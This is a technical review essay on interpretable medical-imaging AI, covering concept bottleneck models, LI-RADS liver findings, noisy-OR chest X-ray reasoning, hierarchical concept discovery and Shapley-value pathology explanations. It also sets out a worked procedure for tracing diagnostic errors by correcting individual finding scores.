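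It is less clear that the ability to tell findings apart carries over. About 66% of the test scans (1,030 of 1,563) have none of the lesions in the study. A model could rank every scan with a lesion above every scan without one, yet be unable to distinguish one kind of lesion from another. Scans with any given disease would then rank above all the lesion-free scans and, on average, half of the rest, for an AUROC of at least 0.83. At 95% specificity, the model would catch about 15% of cases or slightly more. For hepatocellular carcinoma, the actual AUROC is 0.834 and the sensitivity is 7.4%, so a general ability to spot lesions could account for that result. The figures for cholangiocarcinoma, 0.932 and 57.8%, are much better evidence that the model recognises the disease by its findings.

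A public collection of 482 scans removes this ambiguity because every scan shows one of four kinds of tumour, so detecting a lesion does not help to tell them apart. The AUROC on these scans averaged 0.639 for diseases unseen in training. For hepatocellular carcinoma it was 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.512 to 0.648), and the version with disease names did slightly better at 0.615. Differences between hospitals explain some of this drop, since even the model trained on all the diseases averaged only 0.743 on these scans. For metastases, training on the disease lowered the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.596, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. One possible explanation is that giving every metastasis the same findings taught the maps something false.

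Hou and colleagues also show maps from scans with two diseases. In one scan, the low-density map covers both a metastasis and a haemangioma, while the maps for rim enhancement, peripheral washout and an ill-defined margin cover only the metastasis. These maps could come from a model that recognises each finding, or from one in which the last three maps all detect metastasis instead.

Settling the matter would require measuring the accuracy of individual findings, which Hou and colleagues do not report. The most useful cases would be atypical ones, such as carcinomas without washout, where a map that had learned the disease would wrongly show washout. A dataset called AMPLIFAI may be suitable. According to PYCAD, a medical imaging developer, it was released in August 2026 and contains 590 liver CT cases with separate outlines for arterial hyperenhancement, washout and capsule.

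### Reasoning from diseases to findings

With the soft minimum, a single missing finding almost rules out a disease. But typical findings are often absent in patients who have the disease, and a clinician would usually count a missing one as evidence against the disease without ruling it out. In the same MRI comparison, cholangiocarcinomas lacked washout about four times as often as hepatocellular carcinomas did, so the absence of washout should divide the odds of hepatocellular carcinoma over cholangiocarcinoma by about four.

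XpertCausal, the chest X-ray model of Rafferty and colleagues, handles evidence this way. Of the 66 possible links between its 11 findings and six labels, the radiologist marked 10 as strong, 11 as weak and 45 as absent. An enlarged heart has a strong link to cardiac failure and no other links. Opacities have three links, all weak, to pneumonia, cardiac failure and suspected malignancy.

The links run from disease to finding. If y is the set of diseases present, the probability of finding k is

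P(c_k = 1 | y) = 1 − (1 − λ_k) Π_j (1 − η_jk),

where the product runs over the diseases in y. Here η_jk is the probability that disease j produces finding k, and λ_k is a background rate for findings with no listed cause. (The literature calls λ_k a "leak term", which has nothing to do with leakage in concept scores.) This formula is a "noisy-OR": any one of the diseases can produce the finding, but none is certain to. In an invented example, opacities have a background rate of 0.05, pneumonia produces them with probability 0.6 and cardiac failure with probability 0.5. When both diseases are present, the probability of opacities is 1 − (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.81.

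A clinician needs the reverse, the probability of each disease given the findings. The model calculates this with Bayes' rule, P(y | c) = P(c | y)P(y) / Σ P(c | y′)P(y′), where P(y) is how common each combination of diseases is in the training data and the sum runs over all combinations. Six labels allow at most 64 combinations, so a computer can evaluate them all.

To continue the example, suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia, 20% have cardiac failure, and the two occur independently. One patient's X-ray shows opacities.

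| Diseases present | Probability before the X-ray | Probability of opacities | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 18% |
| Pneumonia only | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.050 | 25% |
| Cardiac failure only | 0.18 | 0.525 | 0.095 | 48% |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.016 | 8% |

The opacities raise the probability of pneumonia from 10% to about a third, and that of cardiac failure from 20% to 56%. An enlarged heart has a background rate of 5%, and cardiac failure produces one with probability 70%. If the X-ray also shows an enlarged heart, the probability of cardiac failure rises to about 95%. The probability of pneumonia falls to about 17%, although the radiologist drew no link between pneumonia and heart size, because cardiac failure now explains the opacities. Doctors often reason this way, but a rule that scores each disease separately from its own list of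 findings can't.

The radiologist's links improved calibration as well as AUROC. Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.008 with them and 0.010 when the model learned its links from the data. Some of the learned links were strange. They gave pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) a 0.46 probability of producing the finding "unremarkable", and suspected malignancy a 0.34 probability, possibly because the labels come from phrases in written reports, and a report on a collapsed lung may well call the heart unremarkable.

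Rafferty and colleagues also show that the final link strengths in XpertCausal match the radiologist's judgments, averaging 0.73 for links the radiologist rated strong and 0.10 for those rated weak. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because training started from those judgments and could not add a link the radiologist had left out.

Poor training probably explains much of the direct image classifier's low AUROC (0.683), because the same type of network predicted the 11 findings from the same X-rays with an average AUROC of 0.801. Not all 11 findings describe something visible. "Infection", for example, is strongly linked to pneumonia and is close to being the diagnosis itself.

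One radiologist defined the findings and drew the links. Rafferty and colleagues reply that the findings are standard and that single radiologists routinely write reports. This is a fair defence of the findings but a weaker one of the links, because two radiologists could agree that an X-ray shows nodules and still disagree about whether nodules suggest pneumonia. Without a second radiologist's matrix of links, we can't tell how much the results depend on whose judgment the model uses.

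### From outlines to properties to a decision

A clinician can read the rule in both of these models. The fetal-ultrasound model in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded* (Lin, Feragen and colleagues, 2022) has more levels but learns how to combine them. It assesses whether an image is a "standard plane", a view good enough for measuring the fetus or the mother's cervix. International guidelines define the criteria. For a thigh bone, both ends must be clearly visible, the bone must lie at less than 45° to the horizontal and fill more than half the image, and the measuring marks must be in the right place.

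The model works in three steps:

- A segmentation network outlines the relevant structures, such as the thigh bone or the stomach bubble.
- A second network receives only the parts of the image inside the outlines and scores 27 properties. Some are yes-or-no properties, such as symmetry or a correct angle, and others grade how well a structure shows up, from 0 to 10.
- A small network turns the 27 scores into one of eight answers, standard or non-standard for each of the four body parts.

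Lin and colleagues train each step separately on an expert's labels, so that the scores are less likely to carry hidden information about the answer. They also give the last step an extra input based on Σ ω_i ω_j c_i c_j / Σ ω_i ω_j, where both sums run over pairs of different yes-or-no properties. This ratio is high only when both properties are present in the pairs with large weights, which makes it a learned and much looser version of the guideline's "all of these".

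They used 2,666 images and repeated the experiment on ten random splits. Some classes are rare (only 65 images are standard planes of the head), so the accuracy averaged over the eight classes is more informative than overall accuracy.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Single-layer bottleneck | 86.7% | 59.2% |
| Outlines only | 89.9% | 63.1% |
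| Outlines and properties | 88.2% | 65.1% |
| Outlines, properties and pairs | 88.6% | 66.5% |

Most of the improvement over the single-layer bottleneck comes from the outlines. Adding the properties lowers overall accuracy by 1.7 points and raises the class average by 2.0, so their effect on the decision is unclear. But they match the guideline and give a clinician something to check.

The outlines also make the property scores more trustworthy. Lin and colleagues digitally painted over single organs, whose visibility scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1, should then have dropped to zero. The erased umbilical vein scored 0.15 on average with the single-layer bottleneck and 0.02 with the three-step model. An erased cavity in the fetal brain scored 0.24 and 0.06, respectively. In one abdominal image, the single-layer bottleneck still gave the erased vein 0.48, which led to a wrong decision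 about the plane. But the three-step model also gave an erased stomach bubble 0.54 on average, so restricting a network to the right region reduces this kind of error without eliminating it.

A clinician can correct this model at two levels, by redrawing an outline or by changing a property score. Replacing all the predicted outlines with ones drawn by the expert raised overall accuracy only from 88.6% to 89.0%, because the predicted outlines were already good. Correcting properties improved the decisions more, and it helped this model more than it helped the single-layer bottleneck. Clinicians in pilot tests found the outlines quick to take in, but property scores are much easier to correct.

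### Explanations written from a guideline

*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes MedCBR, a system for breast cancer that scores 15 descriptors on ultrasound and 31 on mammograms, such as spiculated margins or an irregular shape. For each training image, a vision-language model uses the image, the descriptors, the diagnosis and the reporting guideline to write a paragraph like those in a radiologist's report. An image network then learns both to match images to these paragraphs and to predict the descriptors and the diagnosis.

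For a new patient, a second language model receives the predicted diagnosis, the descriptors that scored at least 50%, and guidance from BI-RADS, the ACR's breast reporting system. It does not receive the image. It explains what each descriptor implies and assigns a BI-RADS category, which indicates how likely cancer is.

The descriptors constrain the generated text but do not affect the diagnosis, because the image network is a multi-task model that predicts the two separately. If a radiologist deleted "spiculated margins", the text would probably change, but the predicted probability of cancer would stay the same. The instructions to the language model also begin with "Assuming the diagnosis is correct". The language model therefore writes a justification for a diagnosis that the image network has already made without using the descriptors.

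In one mammogram from the paper, the lesion is benign but the image network predicts cancer. According to the generated text, a regular shape strongly favours a benign lesion, but the obscured margins and moderate density put it in category 4, a suspicious finding. The text can sometimes contradict the prediction, however. When Harmanani and colleagues applied the system to photographs of birds, the text noted that the red underparts and hooked bill of a supposed house wren conflicted with the field guide.

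A breast radiologist scored the texts for 20 cases of each image type. On ultrasound, MedCBR scored 95% for interpreting descriptors correctly, 98% for combining them and 86% for choosing the category. MedGemma, a general medical vision-language model, scored 100%, 100% and 99%, but detected only 35% of the cancers. The radiologist judged whether the text followed from the predicted descriptors and the guideline. A model could therefore score well with descriptors that were wrong for the patient, so these scores are not evidence that an explanation is true.

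Harmanani and colleagues also built versions in which the diagnosis does depend on the descriptors. When trained with the guideline-based reports, the strict bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.920 on ultrasound and 0.831 on mammograms, compared with 0.942 and 0.840 for MedCBR. These scores are about 0.02 and 0.01 lower, but the bottleneck's diagnosis would respond to a clinician's corrections.

### LI-RADS features beside a direct cancer score

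Two recent liver models have the same problem, but it is less obvious because they use the features of LI-RADS and so appear to follow its rule. *An interpretable deep learning method for early hepatocellular carcinoma diagnosis* (Sarfati, Bône and colleagues, 2026) describes a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of eight numbers into a probability. One number is the lesion's size. Three come from simple formulas for arterial hyperenhancement, washout and capsule, and three from neural networks trained on radiologists' labels for the same features. The last is the output of a network trained to recognise hepatocellular carcinoma directly.

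The formulas are unusually easy to check. For arterial hyperenhancement, the model subtracts the liver's median brightness in the arterial phase from the lesion's, and a radiologist could repeat this by measuring both regions on screen. But the formulas simplify the findings. The washout formula makes the same subtraction in the venous phase, so a cyst that is dark in every phase would get a value like that of a lesion with washout, although no contrast has left it. The regression can distinguish the two only through its other inputs.

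On 84 lesions from the hospitals that supplied the training data, the model correctly classified 67 and radiologists using LR-5 correctly classified 62. On 171 lesions from a Korean hospital, the model identified 93% of the carcinomas and radiologists identified 78%. The model's specificity there was 74%, but the radiologists' is unknown because they had not recorded the features of the lesions that were not carcinomas. Someone has to outline each lesion by hand before the model can classify it. The study excluded lesions over 40 mm and those radiologists had placed in LR-1, LR-2 or LR-M.

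The direct cancer score is a side channel, so if a radiologist corrects the washout inputs, the probability changes but still includes the cancer network's original score. The regression may also rely too heavily on that score. Sarfati and colleagues fitted it to scores for the same 196 lesions they had used to train the networks, and the cancer network was probably more accurate on those lesions than it would be on new patients.

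In *Explainable HCC Diagnosis on Dynamic Contrast-Enhanced MRI with a Li-RADS Concept Bottleneck*, Monnin, Jeltsch and colleagues (2026) train one network with four outputs: arterial hyperenhancement, washout and capsule (as a single output), the lesion's form, and an LR-5 score. They report that it diagnoses about as well as a network with a single output, and that its heatmaps are more accurate and more stable when the image changes slightly. Predicting the outputs jointly doesn't by itself make the LR-5 score depend on the other three.

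Monnin and colleagues also derive their feature labels automatically, from brightness in and around the lesion, so radiologists don't have to label every lesion. But a network that matches these labels has learned to reproduce a brightness formula, and whether that formula agrees with radiologists would have to be checked separately.

### Levels that are places

Clinicians can also arrange a model's levels by anatomy. *Clinically-Grounded Hierarchical Classification for Consistent Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Moon, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents CHASE, which labels chest X-rays with 9 regions, 17 sub-regions and 28 findings or diseases. For example, it may label an X-ray "lung", "lower left lung" and "pneumonia". Its hierarchy is based on location rather than composition.

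Training discourages contradictions between levels with a penalty, Σ π_c(1 − π_p), where π_p is the probability that a region is abnormal and π_c is the probability of a finding in that region. If the model gives consolidation 0.9 and the lung 0.2, the pair adds 0.72 to the penalty. Swapping the two probabilities reduces this to 0.02, which is appropriate because a radiologist may well see that a lung is abnormal before deciding what is wrong with it.

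CHASE reached AUROCs of 0.826 for regions, 0.803 for sub-regions and 0.848 for findings. An ordinary network that predicted all 54 labels at once reached 0.732, 0.702 and 0.770. Separate networks for each level did about as well as CHASE on sub-regions and findings, and better on regions, at 0.847. The hierarchy therefore recovers most of the performance lost by training on all the labels together, but it doesn't predict findings noticeably better than separate networks do.

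Moon and colleagues also measure consistency, meaning that no finding has a higher probability than the places above it in the hierarchy. Consistency rose from 70.2% for the ordinary network to 74.3%, and to 78.7% with a heavier penalty, which lowered the AUROC for findings to 0.837. These figures are hard to judge because the penalty and the measure both cover every place where a finding could occur, and the 28 findings have 197 permitted paths, or about seven each. If the penalty is taken literally, a model that correctly places pneumonia only in the lower left lung is penalised for each of the other lung zones.

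When in use, CHASE computes its three levels from three different depths of the network, and no level receives another's output. Correcting "lower left lung" to "lower right lung" would therefore not change the probability of pneumonia. Consolidation and pneumonia are both on the lowest level, so the model cannot represent one as evidence for the other.

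## Models that learn their levels from data

Hou and colleagues based their list of 40 liver findings on guidelines that radiologists had already published. Often no such list exists, or hospitals have labelled only its broad entries, such as "opacity" on a chest X-ray but not "consolidation". Several research groups have therefore tried training models to find finer levels themselves, or to learn how one level feeds into the next.

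### Splitting a labelled concept

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, start from a concept embedding model, a relative of the bottleneck. A strict bottleneck passes on one number per concept, while this model passes on a vector (16 numbers in their experiments):

ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

Here p is the probability that the concept is present, and the network computes c⁺ and c⁻ from the image to represent "present" and "absent". Two X-rays with the same probability of opacity can therefore have different opacity vectors, and the difference may reflect the type of opacity in each.

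One of their tests shows how much a vector can hold beyond its name. The model sees two handwritten digits from 0 to 6 and predicts their sum, but the only labelled concepts are whether each digit is greater than three. Even with perfect answers to both questions, the best guess would be right for only 13 of the 49 possible pairs, or 27%. A strict bottleneck reached 23% and the concept embedding model 92%, so the vectors named "greater than three" must have encoded more or less which digit was there. This is leakage, and concept splitting puts it to use:

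1. Train a concept embedding model on images with coarse concept labels and class labels.
2. Collect its vectors for one concept, and separate the images where it predicts the concept from those where it doesn't.
3. Fit a sparse autoencoder to each group. This network rewrites every vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, on average 32 out of 12,288.
4. Treat each dictionary entry as a candidate sub-concept, and label the images that activate it as having that sub-concept.
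5. Train a new, hierarchical model on the original labels and the machine-made ones.

People need to supply only the coarse labels and the classes. A sub-concept from the "present" group can occur only with its parent, so the resulting hierarchy divides concepts into types. The method might divide arterial hyperenhancement into rim and nonrim types, but it cannot discover that washout and a capsule together suggest carcinoma.

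The hierarchical model computes a parent's probability as p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), where p⁺ is the highest probability among the sub-concepts that require the parent and p⁻ is the highest among those that exclude it. If nonrim enhancement scores 0.9, rim enhancement scores 0.1 and a sub-concept that excludes enhancement scores 0.3, then enhancement scores ½(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.8. When a user marks one sub-concept as present, the model marks the parent as present and sets the other sub-concepts that require it to zero. Setting the others to zero works for rim and nonrim enhancement, but it would be a mistake for opacities, since an X-ray can show consolidation and a nodule at once.

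To test whether the sub-concepts are meaningful, Hill and colleagues used five datasets with known finer labels, hid those labels during the search, and then compared them with the sub-concepts the search found. The average AUROC for the discovered sub-concepts ranged from 0.85 for bird colours to 0.93 for digits and shapes. A control model with the same structure but no machine-made labels scored 0.73 to 0.88.

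These averages exclude the failed matches. The researchers paired each hidden concept with the sub-concept that matched it best, dropped pairs with an AUROC of 0.7 or less, and discarded every sub-concept without a partner before training the final model. They therefore used the hidden labels both to name the sub-concepts and to select them. A hospital without labels for consolidation would have to do both by hand.

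### What the user study tested

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs, had no hidden labels to use, so Hill and colleagues asked 20 volunteers instead, mostly students, colleagues, friends and family. A program had named each sub-concept by using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose from 20,000 common English words.

| Question | Agreement, discovered sub-concepts | Agreement, random control |
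|---|---|---|
| Is the sub-concept an example of its parent? | 67.9% | 4.0% (random words) |
| Does this image show the sub-concept? | 54.8% | 0.9% (random images) |

The 67.9% includes 7.3% of answers that the two names meant the same thing, meaning the method had found no finer distinction. For the second question, 38.7% of answers were a plain no. A no could mean that the images didn't belong together, or that they did but the program chose the wrong word, and the results don't show which. The groupings clearly aren't arbitrary, although random words and images are easy to beat. The task required no expertise, and a list of common words is unlikely to include a good name for nonrim arterial hyperenhancement.

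A follow-up, *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), adds a third level by giving each dictionary entry a smaller dictionary, whose entries can become active only when the parent entry does. On computer-generated kitchen scenes, the method found ingredients such as apples with an AUROC of 0.80 and varieties such as red apples with 0.79, again counting only those that matched a known label. Correcting a discovered concept often improved the final prediction, but for some concepts it changed nothing or made the prediction worse.

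### Concept lists from a language model

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses no human concept labels. For ImageNet, the language model GPT-4 sorts the 1,000 classes into 61 broader groups and lists the features that help people recognise each group. The features for the specific classes come from a similar list in earlier work. CLIP rates how well every feature fits every training image, and the bottleneck model learns to reproduce those ratings.

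The model has two classifiers. One predicts the broad class from abstract concepts, such as "dog" from fur and four legs. The other predicts the specific class from concrete concepts, such as "border collie" from black and white fur. Neither receives the other's output, and nothing links an abstract concept to a concrete one. Training only encourages the two sets of concepts to respond to the same part of the image and the two predicted classes to agree.

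The two levels of the explanation don't always agree. On ImageNet, the predicted specific class belonged to the predicted broad class for 84.4% of images, up from 80.8% without the training term that encourages agreement. A liver model built this way could classify a lesion as malignant at one level and as a simple cyst at the other. Correcting a concrete finding would also leave the broad diagnosis unchanged.

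The two-level model was more accurate on ImageNet's specific classes, at 75.5% against 72.0% for an earlier label-free model with one level. Giving the earlier model as many concepts as the new one raised its accuracy only to 72.1%, so the number of concepts doesn't explain the gain. Xie and colleagues also asked 50 online raters to score explanations of 35 images from 1 to 5. For helping raters understand the classification, the two-level explanations averaged 3.39 and the one-level explanations 2.85. For accuracy, the averages were 3.38 and 2.84. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations are, but not how faithful they are to the model.

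*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) describes a similarly named method that takes its hierarchy from an existing taxonomy, or builds one automatically if there is none. It represents a picture of a cat as "animal", plus the step from animal to mammal, plus the step from mammal to cat. Its theory assumes that the concepts in an image lie on a single path down the tree. This assumption fails for a chest X-ray with both consolidation and a broken rib.

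Hill et al. and Xie et al. tested their models only on everyday and synthetic images of birds, other animals, street and indoor scenes, digits, shapes and kitchens. None of their experiments involved medical images or clinicians' judgements.

### A brain-tumour model with tissue features and biomarkers

In *ConceptM3oE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a two-level model for brain tumours in children and young adults. They chose the concepts at each level, but the model learned during training how the first level informs the second.

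The first level has five microscopic tissue features: cellularity (how densely packed the cells are), pleomorphism (how much the cells vary in appearance), mitotic activity (how many are dividing), necrosis (dead tissue), and Rosenthal fibres, which are typical of one slow-growing tumour. The second level has five biomarkers, such as the protein GFAP and the mutation H3K27M. A pathologist can look for necrosis on the slide the model used, but needs a separate laboratory stain to check H3K27M.

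GPT-4 extracted the tissue-feature labels from the pathology reports of 199 cases. In a sample of 20 reports, its labels agreed with a pathologist's more than 85% of the time for cellularity and necrosis, but only 70–75% of the time for pleomorphism and mitotic activity. The biomarker labels came from recorded stain results.

The model is a "mixture of experts", in which several sub-networks each make a prediction and a gate sets the weight of each prediction. One expert specialises in the tissue image, one in a graph of which cells are neighbours, one in evidence found in both, and one in evidence that appears only when the two are combined. Each expert has its own concept scores, so a slide gets four scores for mitotic activity.

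For high-grade and low-grade tumours of the central nervous system, the cell-graph expert receives more than half the weight (0.56 and 0.53), but it predicts few of the concepts well. Its predictions for cellularity, mitotic activity and the biomarker ALK1 are near or below chance. The expert with the most influence on these diagnoses therefore evidently uses a lot of information that the ten concept names don't describe.

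### A proof that makes the concepts optional

In this model each concept vector has an extra term:

ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻ + ψ(z)

Here z stands for the expert's raw internal values, and ψ(z) is a learned summary of them called a residual. Wang and colleagues added the residual because ten concepts can't cover everything on a slide that matters for the diagnosis. The biomarker level also receives z directly, alongside the vectors for the tissue features.

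They prove that adding concepts to the raw values loses nothing. Let B be all the concept vectors and Y the diagnosis. The combined list [z, B] contains z, so it can't hold less information about Y:

I(z; Y) ≤ I([z, B]; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A predictor that receives [z, B] can also give B a weight of zero and reproduce any prediction it could have made from z alone, so the lowest achievable training error can't rise. And because the model computes B from z, B contains nothing new, and the two amounts of information are equal.

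The argument is correct, but it relies on the predictor being able to ignore the concepts to preserve accuracy. It would hold even if B were ten meaningless functions of z. The concepts could therefore play no part in a diagnosis, and the argument gives no reason to treat them as its full explanation. The proof also assumes that the predictor keeps z intact, but the model's diagnosis predictor receives z only after it passes through the concept vectors.

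Wang and colleagues' comparisons show how much of the diagnosis depends on information outside the scores. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 of the four tumour classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Version | Full concept vectors | Scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue features and biomarkers, two levels | 0.747 | 0.368 |
| Biomarkers only | 0.749 | 0.415 |
| Tissue features only | 0.773 | – |

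The two-level model's macro-F1 falls by half when it uses only the scores. Part of this drop may come from poor training, since strict bottlenecks perform poorly on rare classes and the scores-only versions used the same settings as the other versions. In a separate experiment, removing the residuals but keeping the vectors lowered macro-F1 only from 0.769 to 0.736, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.12 between test rounds. Most of the unnamed information is probably in the concept vectors, as in the digit test, so removing the residual would not make this model a strict bottleneck.

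Wang and colleagues also estimate mutual information with the diagnosis directly, reporting 12.3 to 14.2 nats for the concept vectors and at most 3.3 for the scores. But mutual information with a four-class diagnosis can't exceed ln 4, about 1.4 nats, so the estimates are wrong as absolute amounts and the macro-F1 figures are the better evidence.

The concept labels seemed to help when data were scarce. With 50 training slides, the two-level model's macro-F1 was 0.667, against 0.564 for a similar model without concepts. With 164 slides, the difference was small. The two-level version did worse than the version with tissue features alone in one comparison and better in another, so it is unclear whether the second level helps.

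An independent neuropathologist reviewed the model's top concepts on four slides that the model had diagnosed correctly, one per tumour class. On the high-grade slide, five of six concepts matched. The exception was mitotic activity, which the model scored at 0.019 although the pathology report recorded six dividing cells in ten high-power fields. The neuropathologist called the concepts for the ependymoma slide reasonable but not enough to justify the diagnosis, which experts base largely on the tissue's structure and growth pattern. The model diagnosed this slide correctly even though its vocabulary has no concept for growth pattern.

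Wang and colleagues identified these top concepts by multiplying each concept vector by the output's sensitivity to it. They acknowledge that this doesn't measure what would happen if a concept were absent, and leave that experiment to future work.

### Shapley values for regions, glands and cells

In *Explain Any Pathological Concept*, Xu, Hou and Chen (2025) explain already trained models by dividing each image into parts. They studied three pathology foundation models, CONCH, UNI and Virchow, each with a small added classifier that separates adenomas (benign growths that can become cancer) from normal colon tissue. Segmentation programs outline the parts at three levels, averaging 2 regions, 4 units such as glands, and 286 cells per image.

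Each part then gets a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's result fairly among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the parts in set S are visible. For n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_k [1/C(n−1, k)] Σ_{|S|=k} [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where k runs from 0 to n − 1, the inner sum covers every set of k parts without i, and C(n−1, k) is the number of such sets. In words, it is the average change in the output when part i becomes visible, over all the orders in which the parts could appear.

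Suppose an image has two glands, and the probability of adenoma is 0.50 with neither visible, 0.80 with only gland A, 0.60 with only gland B, and 0.95 with both. Gland A adds 0.30 if it appears first and 0.35 if it appears second, so its value is the average, 0.325. Gland B's value, calculated the same way, is 0.125. The two values sum to 0.45, the full rise in probability.

With 286 cells there are about 10⁸⁶ possible sets, so Xu and colleagues sample some of them. They also replace the foundation model with a small network that receives only a list of which cells are visible and is trained to imitate the foundation model's output. Strictly speaking, the Shapley values are therefore those of the small network, not the foundation model.

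The table gives accuracy at each level.

| Model | Cells | Units | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 2.0% | 86.8% | 97.1% |
| CONCH | 8.3% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Virchow | 3.1% | 87.1% | 94.2% |

The figures for cells look odd, because guessing between two classes should give about 50%. All nine correspond to whole numbers of images out of 840, the number of adenomas in the test set, so they are probably the share of adenomas recognised. If so, the models classified at least nine in ten adenomas as normal at the cell level, and a map of the cells that support "adenoma" explains a prediction the models didn't make for most adenomas.

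Xu and colleagues also remove parts in order of importance and measure how much the prediction changes. UNI's prediction changed least at the cell level, which they interpret as a sign that UNI combines information from many cells. It might equally mean that UNI hardly relies on the cells, because the surrounding tissue is still visible.

In the conference's published reviews, one reviewer objected that an outlined gland isn't a pathological concept in the way that necrosis or abnormal nuclei are. Xu and colleagues replied that they meant visual parts of an image, and that showing which areas a model focuses on helps clinicians judge whether its focus is reasonable. Two other reviewers recommended acceptance, but the objection seems right. The levels are regions of the image, so a high value for a gland has the same limitation as a bright patch on a heatmap. Each level's values are also calculated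 separately, so a gland's value need not equal the sum of its cells' values. Xu and colleagues did not test the maps with pathologists.

### The work that remains after discovery

Discovering sub-concepts from data reduces the labelling needed for training images, but someone then has to work out what each sub-concept represents. If concept splitting divided arterial hyperenhancement in two, the halves might be rim and nonrim, large and small lesions, or images from two brands of scanner. A radiologist would have to look at images from each half, propose a name, and check it on images not used to choose it. Measuring a sub-concept's accuracy would still require some fine-grained labels, though far fewer than training on such labels would.

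The amount of checking grows with the number of concepts. *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to more than 120 million tissue patches from 32 cancer types and obtained a flat list of about 10,000 unlabeled concepts. A pathologist who spent five minutes naming each one would need more than 800 hours.

The images that activate a concept most strongly are often not enough to show what it means, because a patch of tissue contains many things at once. The team therefore built a second model that generates a series of images in which one concept gradually increases, such as one with more and more lymphocytes. Pathologists used both kinds of image to confirm what concepts meant. The generated series makes a concept easier to isolate, but pathologists have to trust that the generator changed only that concept.

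Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) automate the interpretation with pathology-specific vision-language models and a ready-made bank of tissue concepts. They also provide a seven-task benchmark with reference descriptions curated by pathologists. Automatic naming saves the most time when there are many concepts, but in Hill and colleagues' study, people often disagreed that an image showed the automatically named concept, even when the images were photographs of everyday things.

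## Correcting a finding to trace an error

Once a model's findings have names that a clinician can check, the clinician can trace a wrong diagnosis back to the observation that caused it. This works cleanly only where the diagnosis depends on the finding scores and nothing else, as in a strict bottleneck or a fixed rule. The procedure has five steps:

1. Read the image and note whether each finding is present, ideally before seeing the model's scores.
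2. List the findings on which the reading and the model disagree.
3. Replace one of the model's scores with the clinician's value and recompute the diagnosis.
4. Put the original score back and repeat with the next finding on the list.
5. If no single replacement changes the diagnosis, try pairs, then larger groups.

If replacing a finding corrects the diagnosis, the model's error depended on that finding. If the diagnosis stays the same, the model may still have misread the finding, but that misreading did not decide this patient's diagnosis.

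### A worked trace

Suppose a biopsy shows that the 15 mm liver lesion is a hepatocellular carcinoma, and a model like that of Hou and colleagues has missed it. The model combines four findings with the soft minimum at a sharpness (β) of 10 and reports a carcinoma if the result is at least 0.5. In this invented case it scores arterial hyperenhancement at 0.9, low density at 0.8, the capsule at 0.7 and washout at 0.2. The carcinoma score is then

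(0.9e⁻⁹ + 0.8e⁻⁸ + 0.7e⁻⁷ + 0.2e⁻²) / (e⁻⁹ + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁷ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.21.

The radiologist sees all four findings clearly and enters 0.9 for each, one at a time.

| Score replaced | Carcinoma score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.205 |
| Low density, from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.205 |
| Capsule, from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.203 |
| Washout, from 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.755 |
| All three | 0.900 |

Only correcting the washout takes the score past 0.5, so the misread washout caused the miss. This is predictable because the washout score carries 99% of the weight in the formula.

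In the capsule row, confirming the finding slightly lowers the carcinoma score, even though the rule requires that finding. If w is a finding's share of the weight, a its score and S the carcinoma score, then S changes with a at the rate w[1 − β(a − S)]. This rate is negative when a exceeds S by more than 1/β, which is 0.1 here. The effect is tiny, but it could puzzle a clinician who tests the model one finding at a time.

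Correcting one finding at a time can also miss the cause of an error. If the model had scored both the capsule and washout at 0.2, correcting either one alone would leave the carcinoma score at about 0.20, because the other low score would still limit it. Correcting both would raise it to 0.85. When a rule accepts alternative findings, there can instead be more than one sufficient correction. Under LI-RADS, if a model misses both washout and a capsule in a 25 mm lesion with arterial hyperenhancement, correcting either one gives LR-5, although the clinician may have expected a single cause.

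A false positive finding can also cause a missed diagnosis. When a rule requires a finding to be absent, Hou and colleagues' formula uses 1 minus that finding's score. The rule for a simple cyst requires no arterial enhancement, so a mistaken enhancement score of 0.8 would enter the formula as 0.2 and lower the cyst's score, just as the missed washout lowered the carcinoma's.

### Four sources of error

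If correcting every finding at once fixes the diagnosis, the model misread at least one of them. If the diagnosis is still wrong, the fault is in the composition rule, the vocabulary or the reference label (the diagnosis the researchers treat as correct).

If the rule for combining findings is wrong, the model can give the wrong diagnosis even when it scores every finding correctly. For example, the soft minimum misses a 25 mm carcinoma that has washout but no capsule, although LI-RADS would classify it as LR-5. If the model correctly scores the capsule at 0.1 and the other three findings at 0.9, the result is 0.10. A radiologist could correct the diagnosis by changing the capsule score to 0.9, which raises the result to 0.90, but the explanation would then include a capsule that isn't there, and nobody would learn that the rule needs changing. Changing a score therefore traces an error only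 if the image supports the new score.

If the vocabulary lacks a finding, two patients can have identical scores but different diagnoses, and no rule based on those scores can classify both correctly. For example, two 25 mm lesions might both have arterial hyperenhancement without washout or a capsule, but only one has grown enough since an earlier scan to be LR-5. Growth isn't among Hou and colleagues' 40 findings, so correcting those findings wouldn't distinguish the two lesions. Growth would have to be added to the vocabulary, or the clinician would need another way to enter it.

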